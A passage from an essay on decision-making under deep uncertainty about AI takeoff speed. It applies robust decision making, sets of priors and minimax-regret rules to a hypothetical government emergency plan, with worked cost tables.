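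Every set of priors needs limits. If it includes all possible priors, the resulting probabilities range from 0 to 100%, and no amount of data narrows that range, because some of the priors start at 0% or 100% and data can't move them. Choosing a set is easier than choosing one prior, but it takes the same kind of judgment.

Readers can then see which answers depend on that judgment. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* objects that standard decision analysis treats a subjective guess like a probability derived from data. It recommends methods that use probabilities of different quality without merging them into one distribution. A takeoff model currently treats the doubling time of past software and the distance to the limits of future software as the same kind of input.

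### Policies that work tolerably well in most scenarios

Robust decision making starts from the available policies instead of the probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recommends this approach for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the model, the priors and their correlations, or the values used to rank outcomes. Takeoff researchers disagree about at least the first two.

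The method can use the same Monte Carlo runs as an ordinary forecast. While a forecaster would report the distribution of results, Lempert and colleagues would sort the runs by whether a policy does well or badly, then look for what the bad runs have in common. Decision-makers can then look for cheap ways to protect themselves in those cases.

Suppose a government has an emergency plan that it would start at full automation and that takes six months to carry out. The plan fails if three years of progress happen first. With *p* at 0.3, constant *r* and no ceiling, it fails under these conditions:

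| Initial speed-up | The plan fails if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | (never fails) |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 0.7 |

The initial speed-up matters at least as much as *r* for this plan. If the speed-up is small, the government has its six months even when software progress accelerates sharply. This is useful because researchers can start measuring AI's effect on research speed before full automation, whereas they can't observe *r* under full automation until it happens.

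No prior was needed to find these conditions, but comparing policies takes one more step. With the published prior on the speed-up, the plan fails with a probability of 23%, 40% or 58%, depending on whether the prior on *r* is uniform in 1/*r*, log-uniform or uniform in *r*. Suppose that full preparation in advance costs 10 units and prevents all the damage, that partial preparation costs 4 and leaves damage of 10 if takeoff is fast, and that doing nothing leaves damage of 40. The expected costs are:

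| Policy | At 23% | At 40% | At 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial preparation | 6.3 | 8 | 9.8 |
| No preparation | 9.2 | 16 | 23.2 |

Partial preparation is cheapest under all three priors, so the government doesn't have to settle on one prior. It would choose differently only if the chance of a fast takeoff were below 13% or above 60%. Lempert and colleagues recommend reporting thresholds like these. In their example, from a 2002 study of emissions cuts, the best near-term strategy depended on the chances of severe climate damage and of a highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties.

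Lempert and colleagues don't claim that the method is objective, since analysts still choose the models, the input ranges and the policies to compare. A reviewer should ask which plausible cases the analysts left out in which the recommended policy might fail. Lempert and colleagues argue that this question encourages analysts to widen their ranges, whereas pressure to reduce the uncertainty in a forecast can lead them to understate it.

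### When both choices are costly

The main objection to all these methods is that some decisions risk serious losses either way, and no compromise keeps both losses small. If the government in the example can't prepare partially, it has to compare a certain loss of 10 from preparing with a possible loss of 40 from waiting. Full preparation is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10/40, or 25%. The prior that gives 23% favors waiting, and the other two favor preparing. Whichever it chooses, the government acts as if it had judged whether the chance is above 25%.

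Rules for deciding without probabilities don't avoid this. One common rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means preparing whenever the possible loss is larger than the cost, however slightly, which is what someone certain of a fast takeoff would do. Another is to minimize the largest regret, meaning the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If preparation costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, the regret is *C* for preparing unnecessarily and *L* − *C* for failing to prepare. The rule favors preparing when

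$$C<L-C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C}{L}<\frac12$$

which is also what someone would do who gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance. Both rules therefore contain an implicit probability, and neither explains why it should be the right one for AI.

One reply is that a decision-maker rarely needs an exact probability. The government only has to judge whether a fast takeoff is more or less than 25% likely. If the possible loss were 400 instead of 40, the threshold would be 2.5%, far below the probability under any of the three priors. Smith and Stern (2011) similarly argue that people can act rationally on climate change even if climate science can't determine the probabilities. This reply is strong when one mistake would be much worse than the other, but it doesn't help much when the threshold falls in the middle of the range.

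Lempert and colleagues concede part of the objection, saying that probabilities are probably more useful when science can define the limits of a problem rigorously, or when there are few ways to protect against several dangers at once. Takeoff hardly meets the first condition, but some of its hardest decisions may meet the second. A government can prepare for both fast and slow takeoffs by paying for better measurements of AI research. Stopping a training run for a year is harder to hedge, because the delay is a loss if takeoff would have been slow, and carrying on may be irreversible if it would have been fast.

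For such a decision, somebody has to weigh the scenarios. If modelers decline, officials will weigh them with less knowledge of the model, as Schneider warned. If modelers publish only their own weights, officials may mistake a guess about the limits of software for a measurement. Publishing the conditional results next to the modelers' weights reduces both risks, because officials can replace the weights without rebuilding the model.
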